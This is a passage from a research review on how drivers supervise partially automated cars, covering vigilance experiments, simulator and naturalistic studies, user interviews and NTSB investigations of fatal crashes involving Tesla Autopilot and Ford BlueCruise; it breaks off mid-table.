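Another kind of experiment also suggests that seeing the hazard isn't the main problem. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), people worked on a visual task for varying lengths of time, then looked at a road scene and pressed a button if they saw a hazard. How long they had been looking away affected neither how many imminent hazards they detected nor how fast. Pressing the button required only recognising the hazard, while a supervising driver must also decide whether avoiding it is their job or the car's.

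The second of these test-track experiments included another failure. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the left lane and stayed there until the driver steered back or, if the driver didn't, for 8 to 18 seconds. Six of the 16 drivers never intervened. Their inaction is harder to blame on slow reactions, because they had several times longer than a driver needs to turn the wheel. However, the other lane was empty, so the drift may not have seemed dangerous.

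Fifteen minutes after this scare, 5 of the 16 drivers in the group still hit the bag. The drift may have taught some of them to rely on the car to correct itself, since a driver who did nothing saw it do so.

There are rival explanations. Four of the five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment said they hadn't noticed it before the car ahead swerved, although they had looked at it earlier. People can look straight at something without noticing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Some drivers also said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target was probably harmless. Two of the five said they had decided not to intervene.

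The experiments also lacked a comparison with manual driving, and some people driving by hand would probably also hit a bag that reappears 3 seconds away. The 28% is therefore the share of these supervising drivers who failed, and it can't be used to measure how much the automation worsened their driving. Even with so little time, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object.

Pipkorn's thesis distinguishes a limitation, such as being unable to detect an object the system was never designed to detect, from a fault, where the system fails at something it was designed to handle. An engineer would treat the two differently, but in both cases the driver sees the car keep going without responding.

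### Forty minutes of watching

The test-track drivers met at most two failures, too few to show whether detection declines during a drive, as it did with Mackworth's clock. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people watch for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), they detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the start. They also found the watching demanding and stressful.

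The same researchers then tested 60 licensed drivers, most of them students aged about 20. The simulated car travelled at 97 km/h along a straight rural road in fog and passed a car stopped at an intersection every 2 or 4 seconds. About one in 19 of these stopped cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and the driver had to press a button when this happened. Each stopped car was in view for only a third of a second.

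Rice University (2019) reported success rates of about 88% at best in the first ten minutes. Accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over the 40 minutes. The drop came between the first and second ten minutes, and performance didn't change significantly after that. This agrees with the older laboratory finding that most of the decline comes early.

Klein and Feltmate describe a growing reluctance to report anything. False alarms also became rarer, so this reluctance, rather than poorer vision, may explain at least part of the decline.

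The experimenters also varied how hard the watching was. People detected fewer dangerous cars when the stopped cars came every 2 seconds instead of every 4, and fewer when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next one would be on. Both effects match older laboratory findings and suggest that drivers will miss more hazards in cities, where hazards are more frequent and less predictable. Greenlee and colleagues conclude that the watching overloads people, and reject boredom as the cause of the decline. But even the slower version showed drivers 15 cars a minute, so it was a weak test of boredom on an empty motorway.

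Drivers' attention also seems to decline faster in an automated car than in one they control (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024, *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*). *Mind the road*, a simulator experiment that recorded brain activity, only partly supports this. Neither the time spent driving nor the driving mode had a significant overall effect on how fast people responded to hazards, but responses became slightly slower over the drive under partial automation and stayed about the same in manual driving.

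These drivers knew from the start that the car couldn't detect the hazards, so they had no reason to rely on it. They still missed at least one hazard in eight, even when they were fresh. The test-track drivers, by contrast, had a large object in front of them and good reason to think the car would handle it. A supervising driver on the road can fail either by missing a hazard or by expecting the car to handle it.

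These numbers don't transfer to real driving, though. In the 60-person experiment, a dangerous car appeared every 38 or 75 seconds on average, far more often than a modern system is likely to fail. A real hazard is easier to detect because it stays in view for longer than a third of a second. But real drivers have phones and passengers to distract them, while the experimenters took away even the participants' watches.

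### Five commutes through a simulated city

Two simulator studies in Munich, with 45 people in total, come closer to how people use a car they own. Each person made five 25-minute drives home from work through a simulated city, with a day or two between drives. The partially automated car stopped for traffic lights, pedestrians and signs, and drivers could take their hands off the wheel. They had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach. The experimenters told them before every drive that they were responsible for monitoring the car, but also asked them to behave naturally and make the trip as comfortable as possible.

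Cameras tracked the drivers' eyes in line with current European requirements. The car warned anyone who looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for 10 seconds in total within any 30-second period.

The 22 people in the first study, in spring 2024, used a system that did not fail until the last drive. The 23 people in the second, that autumn, used the same system, but each drive included five situations it could not handle. In each one, the car issued a takeover request, with a text message and a sound, 4 seconds before the system switched off. Two of the situations in every drive were left turns at two-lane intersections, and another was a junction where the car had to give way. The rest included a red light, a parked postal van and heavy rain.

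In both studies, the car failed without warning about 19 minutes into the fifth drive. A construction barrier blocked the lane, with a crane behind it and a 10 km/h speed limit sign about 50 metres before it. The car did not respond to the sign or the barrier, and still indicated that the automation was active. At 30 km/h, the car would reach the barrier 5.79 seconds after passing the sign.

| | No earlier limits | Earlier limits with takeover requests |
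|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Of those, came within 1.5 s of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Of those, crashed | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered the limits had significantly shorter reaction times, measured from the sign (p = 0.039). The effect was medium-sized.

The study did not test the differences in near misses and crashes for statistical significance. Among all drivers, 8 of 22 in one group and 4 of 23 in the other came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. There were two crashes in one group and one in the other, too few to compare.

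The studies took place months apart, so people were not assigned to the two groups at random. Most participants were young, and 20 of the 23 in the second study were men. The group with limits had taken over on request at least 20 times before the failure. They may have reacted faster because they trusted the car less, or because they had more practice at taking over.

Other measurements partly support the first explanation. The drivers who had met limits reported significantly lower trust and looked more often at the instrument cluster, where the car showed its status. But both groups spent about 20% of the time looking away from the road, and that share didn't change significantly over the five drives. In the group without limits, individual glances away seemed to get longer from the first drive to the fourth, though the researchers didn't test this trend either. The glances got shorter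 again in the fifth drive, possibly because the drivers expected something to happen on the last day.

Three people crashed, although attentive drivers had plenty of time to brake. Hard braking at 7 m/s² stops a car from 30 km/h in 5 metres, so a driver who noticed at the sign that something was wrong had about 5.2 seconds to start braking. That is longer than a driver has when approaching a stationary queue in plain view at 70 mph, and two and a half times as long as when approaching a red light at 35 mph.

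Some of the near misses may not have been caused by looking away. A car braking normally, at 2.5 m/s², can start as late as 14 metres, or 1.7 seconds, before the barrier and still stop in time. A driver who missed the meaning of the sign could therefore watch the barrier, wait for the car to brake as usual, and have only about 1.1 seconds left to act. The sign was the early clue that made the failure easy to catch, but 34 of the 45 drivers acted only after passing it.

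### Comparing the settings

| Setting | Drivers | Hazard | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test track, up to 70 km/h, no request (Victor and Tivesten) | 76 | Bag or inflatable car | Glimpse at 14 s, full view at about 3 s | 21 crashed |
| Test track, takeover request (Pipkorn and colleagues) | 17 | Road works | Request before the hazard came into view | None crashed |
| Simulated city, 30 km/h, no earlier limits (Munich) | 22 | Barrier | Sign at 5.8 s | 2 crashed, 6 others came within 1.5 s |
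| Simulated city, 30 km/h, earlier limits (Munich) | 23 | Barrier | Sign at 5.8 s | 1 crashed, 3 others came within 1.5 s |
| Simulated rural road, 97 km/h (Rice University) | 60 | Cars sticking into the lane | In view for 0.3 s | At best about 88% detected in the first ten minutes |

The crash rate was 28% on the test track and 7% in the simulated city, but the Munich drivers were travelling at less than half the speed and had more than three times as long to act once the clearest cue appeared. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that supervision works better in cities. The calculated times to act in real city failures at 25 to 45 mph are much closer to the 1.6 seconds on the test track.

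The experiments also differ in how much the drivers expected trouble. The Munich drivers without limits had completed more than four faultless drives, but that is still little experience compared with an owner's, whose car may go months without making a dangerous error.

At the other extreme, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, staged an unannounced failure in every automated trial. Each trial lasted under two minutes. Twenty-four people at Delft University of Technology sat in a simulated car that overtook slower traffic on a two-lane rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. In each trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist it had supposedly failed to detect. The experimenters had warned the drivers that the system might cause collisions. Such an experiment can't measure complacency, because the drivers know to expect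 a failure.

The study shows how drivers experience the last step of a takeover, when they correct the car's steering. The drivers could only steer, and in one version the automation kept applying its own force to the wheel while they corrected its steering. The more the car's steering opposed the driver's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers also felt less in control when the wheel resisted. A supervising driver who recognises a steering error in time may still have to push against the system to correct it.

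### Intersections and left turns

In the scenarios with the test-track objects, the foggy road and the Munich barrier, the hazard was in or beside the lane ahead. At an intersection, a supervising driver also has to judge what other road users are about to do.

*Influences of Different Traffic Information on Driver Behaviors* (Yang, Saito and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this in a Japanese driving simulator. Drivers of a Level 2 car met oncoming vehicles at intersections and could take over. Some saw a notice of an upcoming intersection, some saw what the car's sensors were detecting, some saw both, and others saw neither.

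Drivers given only one kind of information let the oncoming vehicle come closer before taking over than drivers given none. Drivers given both kinds showed no such delay and felt significantly safer. A reassuring display can evidently also encourage drivers to wait, which matters when the gap in oncoming traffic is closing. But distance at takeover is an imperfect measure of safety, because a driver who takes over while the other car is still far away may be interrupting a system that was handling the situation properly.

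Wang and colleagues put 48 drivers who were familiar with driver assistance through six failures each in a simulator, all without warning from the car. In one, the car turned left at a junction without traffic lights, where trees and fences blocked the view. Drivers could see these obstructions from about 50 metres away, which gave them a clue that cross traffic might be hidden. In others, a pedestrian crossed against a red light, another stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, or a parked car pulled out into the lane.

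The researchers tested whether a display on the windscreen could help drivers take over. One version drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Another drew the car's planned path, and a third combined the two. The boxes improved drivers' understanding of the situation the most, and the displays seem to have improved takeovers through this understanding. Showing the planned path increased trust more than the boxes did.

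This is close to the unprotected left turn described earlier, but the danger was hidden cross traffic rather than the system choosing too short a gap between oncoming cars. Each driver also met six failures in one session, so by the later ones nobody could still have been relying on the car to be faultless. Only the drivers without an extra display, about 12 people if the groups were equal, supervised using just their view of the road.

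None of the experiments described here measured how people respond when a car they have come to trust turns left into a gap in traffic that is too short. The Munich drivers whose system had limits went through two difficult left turns in every commute, but 4 seconds before each one, the car asked them to take over.

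## How drivers behave and what they believe on public roads

The Munich commuters supervised their simulated car for about two hours in total, but owners supervise theirs for months or years. To see what habits form over that time, researchers put cameras and recorders in cars and let people drive as usual on public roads. These naturalistic studies show everyday behavior, but because they don't stage failures, they rarely show whether a driver who looked away would have coped with one.

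In the early 2010s, Google let its employees use a highway driving system. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, says the employees soon stopped paying attention and that Google turned to building cars that need no driver. This account is weak evidence because Waymo sells driverless rides and the account includes no comparison with people driving by hand.

### A month in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made that comparison. Between November 2016 and May 2019, they lent two Volvo S90 sedans to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires the driver to hold the wheel and warns them when its sensors detect no hands for too long. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024)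 compared each group's first two weeks with its last two.

Analysts reviewed the video and noted when drivers had both hands off the wheel and when they did something that usually requires the eyes and a hand, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating or grooming. They counted only driving on limited-access roads at more than 25 mph, which left 139 hours and about 8,600 miles.

Volvo's dealer updated the cars' software twice during the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for weeks 1 and 2, and the second is for weeks 3 and 4.

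| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with Pilot Assist on | 1.6, then 1.0 | 2.4, then 0.6 | 18.0, then 7.9 |
| Time busy with another task, Pilot Assist | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% |
| Time busy with another task, manual driving | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |
| Both hands off the wheel, Pilot Assist | 0.5%, then 6.2% | 0.1%, then 0.0% | 1.5%, then 2.0% |

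In groups A and B, drivers at first spent a smaller share of their time doing other things when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In the second half of the month, the share with Pilot Assist more than tripled and exceeded the manual share, as expected if people stop watching once they trust the car. Group C's drivers did other things about a third of the time from the start, roughly twice as much as in manual driving, which doesn't fit this pattern.

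The percentages for groups A and B come from very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes, so their 24.7% represents about nine minutes of activity, nearly all of it eating, grooming and the like. One or two long meals could account for much of it. Group A's increases in eating and grooming and in hands-off driving were statistically significant, but its increase in combined activity was not.

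Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. Those who disliked or distrusted it could stop using it, so most of the later data would come from more trusting drivers. Reagan and colleagues think this probably increased the differences in their first analysis of group A. In groups A and C, distraction also rose significantly in manual driving, perhaps because people became more relaxed in a borrowed car fitted with cameras.

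Group C differed from the others in several ways. After the first software update, the automatic steering dropped out less often, and the second update made the hands-on-wheel warning more urgent. The researchers told groups A and B mainly about the system's limits, but told group C more about its benefits. They also recruited group C by weekly highway mileage, and its members drove 74 hours, compared with 36 and 29 in the other groups. The published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may become inattentive sooner.

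The best-known number from these trials, 17, appears with two different meanings. In a correction to its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS wrote that group A's drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the later report, however, 17 is the ratio of the odds of taking both hands off with Pilot Assist to the odds in manual driving, both in weeks 3 and 4. The increase from the first half of the month to the second is about tenfold. Under either comparison, the hands were off for 6.2% of about an hour, or less than four minutes.

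Adaptive cruise control alone had smaller and less consistent effects in the same cars, which suggests that automatic steering is what frees drivers to do other things. IIHS also ran a month-long trial of Tesla's Autopilot. Reuters' *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that some drivers in the two trials easily got around the rules meant to limit distraction.

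### Distraction and drowsiness in larger samples

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research charity of the US motoring clubs, has worked with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute on larger samples. Their first joint study, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2019), used two earlier sets of naturalistic recordings. A later summary, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), reports that drivers in one set, who used their own cars, did more non-driving tasks when adaptive cruise control and lane keeping were both on.

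Drowsiness showed up mainly in the second set. Drivers there looked drowsy in 5.4% of the sampled periods with both systems on and in 3.4% with neither. Automation may have made them sleepy, or they may have switched it on because they were already tired. Non-driving tasks did not significantly change the rate of safety-critical events in either set, and events linked to drowsiness were too few to analyse.

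*Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, June 2025) outlines a study that should help show whether using partial automation makes drivers more drowsy or distracted. It covers more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The researchers will compare periods when the system is on with periods when it is available but off, and check whether drivers turn it on because they are getting drowsy or are about to pick up a phone. The outline contains no findings. The sample is about eight times the size of the Volvo trials', and the cars have newer systems with driver monitoring, which most earlier research lacks.

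### What the pooled studies show

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies comparing partial automation with manual driving. The studies had 1,482 participants in total, and 19 took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. To combine different measures, the paper expressed each difference between partial automation and manual driving in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

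| Outcome | Difference under partial automation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Doing other visual or manual tasks, all studies | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| The same, simulators only | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| The same, real roads only | 0.11 more | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |
| Mental workload | 0.04 less | 0.15 less to 0.08 more |

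The result for gaze is the best supported. It held for glances at the instrument panel and elsewhere, and it didn't differ significantly between roads and simulators. Vasta and Biondi also found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. Drivers may look at the instrument panel to check the car's status rather than because they are distracted, but they also looked less at the road ahead and the mirrors.

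The result for other tasks is much weaker. The three simulator samples produced most of the overall effect, and there were signs of publication bias. On real roads, the average difference wasn't statistically significant.

Averages can hide the change that the Volvo trials found, though. Vasta and Biondi list the first analysis of group A as showing no overall difference in non-driving tasks, because drivers did less than usual at the start of the month and more than usual at the end. Several other road studies in their tables also found differences that the overall result didn't show. Naujoks and colleagues (2016) found no overall difference among 32 drivers, but those who had already used such assistance did more non-driving tasks when it was on. Noble and colleagues (2021) recorded 19 drivers for up to a year and found no general increase in visual tasks, but the drivers looked away more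 often, their longest glances away lasted longer, and they were more likely to browse on a phone.

### Drivers who stayed alert

Other evidence suggests that supervising drivers remain more alert than these figures imply. Fridman and colleagues at MIT reported in 2019 that people using Tesla's Autopilot in everyday driving stayed alert to tricky situations and took over when they needed to.

Researchers who took physiological measurements also found little sign that drivers became less alert. Among the studies that Vasta and Biondi collected, Lohani and colleagues (2021) had 71 people drive on real roads for about 80 minutes. Drivers' heart rate, heart rate variability and response time to a small test signal were about the same under partial automation as in manual driving. McDonnell and colleagues measured brain waves in what appear to be the same two groups of drivers and found no difference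 in the two rhythms they associate with workload and fatigue.

Not all brain measurements agree. Figalová and colleagues (2024) played occasional odd sounds to 30 drivers on the road, and the drivers' brains reacted more strongly when they drove by hand. Vasta and Biondi took this to mean that people had more attention to spare in manual driving, the opposite of what one would expect if automation reduced workload. In a 50-minute simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues, however, manual drivers reported higher workload, though others who drove for 10 or 30 minutes reported no difference.

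According to Tesla's customer data, the car had warned the driver within the previous 7 seconds in 2.5% of lane changes. Taken at face value, this means that drivers' recent behavior had met the monitoring system's requirements in the other 97.5%.

The 2.5% figure is hard to interpret without the overall rate of warnings. If warnings came at random about once every 280 seconds, 2.5% of all moments would fall within 7 seconds after a warning. If drivers get warnings less often than that, lane changes follow warnings more than chance would predict. If warnings are more frequent, lane changes follow them less than chance would predict. Also, a driver who daydreams while facing forward may get no warning.

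### Why the findings conflict

The studies probably disagree mostly because they measure different things. Heart rate shows how aroused a driver is, but a fully awake driver can still be absorbed in a text message. The Volvo analysts recorded what drivers did with their hands, so they counted a driver who held a phone while watching the road as distracted. Drivers in group C held a phone for 9% of driving time.

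The MIT study of Autopilot looked at whether drivers coped with visibly tricky situations. Reagan and colleagues cite research in which drivers tended to start other tasks when they saw no threat ahead. Both studies could be right, because the same driver could eat breakfast on an empty stretch of road and put it down when traffic thickened.

A supervising driver also has to catch failures that occur when the road looks easy. If a car drifts out of its lane on an empty, gently curving highway, the driver has about a second to respond, and nothing in the traffic has prompted them to look up. Staying alert to difficult traffic offers little protection here. Takeovers also reveal only what drivers noticed, so a study that starts from takeovers doesn't count errors that drivers missed and that caused no harm.

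Drivers' experience with partial automation explains part of the remaining difference between studies. In a study by Stapel and colleagues (2019), only drivers who had used partial automation before found it less demanding than manual driving. Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2018) found that experienced users spent more time looking at an extra task on a tablet. Most physiological sessions lasted an hour or two, and according to Vasta and Biondi, an experimenter was in the car in all but one of the workload studies they reviewed, conditions in which few people would start browsing on a phone.

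Time with the system doesn't fully explain drivers' distraction. Most people in the Volvo trials had never used even adaptive cruise control, yet group C was distracted from the first two weeks. Reagan and colleagues describe another study, in which McDonnell and colleagues tested 30 people before and after six weeks with a partially automated car. Workload under automation fell with practice only on a simple interstate, and it was still higher than in manual driving afterwards. The study doesn't show whether people who find supervision tiring look away more to rest from it, or less because they still don't trust the car.

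Differences between the systems may also matter. If Autopilot made frequent mistakes when Fridman and colleagues studied it, they would have kept its drivers in practice. Volvo's first update, by contrast, removed some of the interruptions that had kept drivers steering. This fits the theory that drivers pay less attention when a system is reliable, but no road study has compared more and less reliable versions of a system with the same drivers.

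Most of this evidence comes from highways, so differences between roads can't explain much of the conflict. IIHS excluded city driving. Researchers know least about where drivers look in cities, where drivers supervising the system have the least time to act.

### More than 16,000 takeovers

For their preprint *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips of takeovers on public roads, from 364 drivers and 99 car models. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and the 10 seconds after the system switched off, and combines forward video with data on the car's speed, pedals, steering and distance to the vehicle ahead.

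The recordings come from devices running openpilot, open-source driving software that owners can add to their cars. In about a third of the clips, openpilot was driving, and in the rest it only recorded while the carmaker's own system drove. People who install such software are probably more interested in automation than the average owner. The clips contain no video of the driver, so they don't show where drivers were looking.

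Wang and Zhou focused on 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of those with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, the time a car at 35 mph takes to travel just over a metre. Pressing the brake usually switches such systems off, so in many cases the lead may reflect only the short delay between the driver braking and the system disengaging, rather than the driver catching an error early.

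Experimenters usually measure takeover time from a takeover request, but most of these drivers were already braking or steering while the car's display still showed the automation as active. The recordings can't show why each driver acted. A driver may have seen an error, disliked a small gap or just wanted to drive.

#### Closer after the takeover than before

Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the 5 seconds after disengagement than in the 5 seconds before.

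This doesn't mean that the drivers made matters worse. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b how much harder the car brakes than the one ahead, the time to collision s/c changes at the rate

−1 + s·b/c²

Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 8 m/s, so the time to collision is 5 seconds. That time keeps falling until the driver brakes at least 1.6 m/s² harder than the car ahead. If the driver takes a second to reach that level of braking, the time to collision first drops to about 4 seconds, even though the driver is responding correctly. When a driver takes over while the gap is closing, the time to collision will therefore almost inevitably fall at first.

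In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. In cases where the car was closing in, the conflict took a median of 2.1 seconds to resolve, meaning that the time to collision recovered or the car stopped closing in. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of these conflicts had not resolved within 5 seconds.

Most takeovers were not close calls. In lane-keeping and following cases with a valid reading, the median minimum time to collision fell from 12.8 seconds before the handover to 8.7 seconds after it. The researchers selected a separate set of 749 cases for small margins, hard braking or unusual movement, and this set contains the more dangerous takeovers. In 43% of the set, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. Of those cases, 40% came within 2 seconds of a collision, and 17% involved braking harder than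 5 m/s².

In about 30% of the cases where the car closed rapidly on the vehicle ahead, that vehicle was plainly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded sensor data. These could plausibly be cases where the system failed without warning the driver. Wang and Zhou don't blame a particular sensor, because the logs don't include everything the carmaker's system detected.

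The drivers seem to have responded to how the car was behaving. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to estimate how a human would have driven in the seconds before. A takeover was more likely when the car was closing the gap ahead faster than the modeled driver would have at the same distance. This measure improved predictions only slightly, and it reflects how an average driver behaves rather than what each driver expected the car to do.

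The model also includes a 0.3-second lag between the driver's braking command and the car's response. The times calculated earlier in this report assumed that hard braking starts at full strength. A lag of that size would cut the time available at a red light at 35 mph from 2.0 seconds to about 1.7, and the time available for a car rolling into a left turn from 0.8 seconds to about 0.5.

#### The missing intersections

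These results don't cover turns or stops at lights and signs. Wang and Zhou excluded, with good reason, the 4,192 clips they labelled as turns and the 3,090 they labelled as stops, together 44% of the collection. If a car's system can't detect traffic lights, a driver who brakes at a red one is making a planned stop rather than catching an error.

For a system that does handle lights and turns, the same action might be a correction, an impatient override or a needless takeover. The clips are public, so other researchers could try to separate these cases. This would take careful work, because even for the simpler labels, reviewers who rechecked 325 clips agreed with the original label only 79% of the time.

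### What users say

Cameras can't record what drivers expect the car to do, so IIHS also surveyed about 600 regular users of partial automation (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*). Reagan and colleagues draw two concerns from that survey and from interviews with Tesla owners: some systems fail at critical moments because they are immature, while others work well enough that drivers trust them too much. The potential for misuse seems to exist across carmakers' systems but to vary significantly, so a result from Volvo drivers may not hold for Tesla or General Motors customers.

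In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), drivers said they did more things unrelated to driving as they gained experience with the automation, which matches what the cameras recorded. They also said they were less likely to use the automation where driving was riskier. If that is true, highway figures on distraction would overstate how distracted the same people are in heavy traffic or bad weather.

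Trust did not appear to influence how attentive those drivers said they were. This does not fit well with the idea that people stop watching because they learn to trust the car. But it may only mean that questionnaires measure trust poorly, since a person can say they distrust a system and still rely on it out of habit.

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla owners who used Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving. Some admitted to defeating the steering-wheel sensor to stop the car reminding them to hold the wheel. Others misused the system because they were inexperienced or didn't know its limits, and the two groups need different remedies.

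### Is the city harder to supervise?

*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) contains the most direct accounts of city supervision, from interviews with 17 users of Full Self-Driving between March and July 2024. All had used the system for at least six months, and 15 said they had it on for 90% or more of their driving.

Several drivers preferred highways and long trips, and often avoided busy city streets or unfamiliar routes. One said of city streets that the system "just makes more bad decisions there". Another used it only in traffic jams and on road trips, and a third on stretches of road they knew it handled well. These drivers choose to limit the system to easy conditions, although the car's design does not require it.

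Users described supervision as a different kind of work from driving, because they had to watch both the traffic and how the car handled it. One compared it to having almost two sets of drivers, and another called it babysitting. A user with experience of monitoring aircraft systems was always watching for the car to make a mistake. These users were supervising as intended, but the work sounds demanding.

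Users of partial automation said they could relax on long drives. One reported driving perhaps a mile of a 600-mile trip by hand. Another said it was possible to zone out and not remember driving, and a third admitted briefly falling asleep on the highway. These drivers knew they were supposed to be watching, and their accounts match what vigilance theory predicts for monotonous roads.

These users seem to find city supervision more demanding, mainly because they have more to correct. Some corrections are small, such as pressing the accelerator when the car hesitates, which one user did at intersections and another at stop signs. This keeps traffic moving, but a driver who mistakes a justified pause for hesitation could push the car into a gap that is too short.

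Supervising automation isn't necessarily less safe when it is more demanding. One driver who had been through certain intersections about a hundred times said the car handled them the same way 98 times and then unexpectedly did something different. The driver never fully trusted it and stayed ready to take over. At the same rate, someone who crossed 20 such intersections a day would get a surprise every two or three days, often enough to keep them wary.

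Other users were already finding reasons to relax in town. One said the car often began slowing for pedestrians the driver hadn't yet noticed, and another said it had detected a passing cyclist the driver had missed. Both took this as proof that the system is good, and it may be, but it also means the supervising drivers hadn't seen people the car might have hit.

A sample of 17 people, mostly recruited through social media and personal referrals, can't represent Tesla's customers, and enthusiasts may forgive more errors than other owners. The software has also changed several times since 2024. One user said they had to relearn what the car could and couldn't do after each update, so even what a driver has learned from a year of supervising the system may no longer apply after an update.

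The interviews suggest that city driving kept these users busier in 2024, but they don't show whether the users were also quicker to brake when the car ran a red light. A proper comparison of highway and city driving would need recordings of the same drivers in both settings, with a camera on their eyes and a log of every error the car made, including those the drivers missed. None of the studies described here has all of that.

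## What crash investigations found

Crash investigators mostly study failures that the driver missed, which recordings of everyday driving rarely capture. Modern cars log speed, braking and steering, and a few also log where the driver was looking. Investigators can often work out when the hazard came into view, what the automation did, and whether and when the driver acted.

A good reconstruction proves that a crash can happen in a particular way, for example that a driver can have a stopped car in plain view for several seconds and hit it without braking. It can't show how often this happens, because a driver who brakes in time leaves no crash to investigate. Suppose one system fails 1,000 times and its drivers correct 990 of the failures, while another fails 20 times and its drivers correct ten. Investigators get ten crash files for each system, and the two sets look much the same because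 every file describes a driver who acted late or not at all.

The last moments for braking below are calculated assuming hard braking at 7 m/s², as before. The other times come from the investigators or, where stated, from the carmaker.

### Speeding up towards a barrier

*Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds of a crash in Mountain View, California. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates serious transport accidents. On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old man was driving to work in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. At a left exit, the car moved out of its lane into the gore, the triangle of pavement between the main road and the exit lane. It hit the end of a concrete barrier, and the driver died.

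| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | The car follows another at 64 to 66 mph, 83 feet behind it, with cruise control set to 75 mph |
| 5.9 | The car steers left towards the gore, 560 feet from the barrier |
| 3.9 | The car no longer detects a vehicle ahead and starts to accelerate from 62 mph, 375 feet from the barrier |
| 2.0 | Last moment for hard braking (calculated) |
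| 0 | The car hits the barrier at 71 mph |

The driver neither braked nor steered. He had about 3.9 seconds between the first wrong steering movement and the last moment for braking. That is about three times the earlier estimate for a car drifting out of its lane, because the empty gore gave him room to correct the error. The car didn't warn him, and its collision avoidance systems weren't designed to detect this kind of obstacle.

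The acceleration could easily have misled even a driver who was half paying attention, because drivers usually want the car to speed up once the vehicle ahead has gone. In this case, the Tesla had left the lane that the vehicle ahead was still in.

A similar crash happened in Culver City, California, two months earlier. According to Consumer Reports, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle in a carpool lane at 21 mph. When that vehicle changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph, with a stopped fire truck ahead. The car detected the truck and displayed a warning 0.49 seconds before hitting it at 31 mph. Hard braking from 31 mph has to start a full second before impact, so the warning came too late to prevent the crash. The driver told investigators that he hadn't seen the truck until after the crash.

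In Mountain View, the NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot steering into the gore area and to the driver's failure to respond. It thought he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the automation. The car detected no steering force from his hands during the last six seconds, although hands resting lightly on the wheel may not register. The agency also found that he would most likely have survived if the state had repaired the barrier's crash cushion, which another car had wrecked 11 days earlier.

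### Two Fords and three stopped cars

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit stationary cars at night within nine days of each other, killing three people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes a record of the driver's gaze, which the Mountain View investigators lacked.

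| Seconds before impact | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
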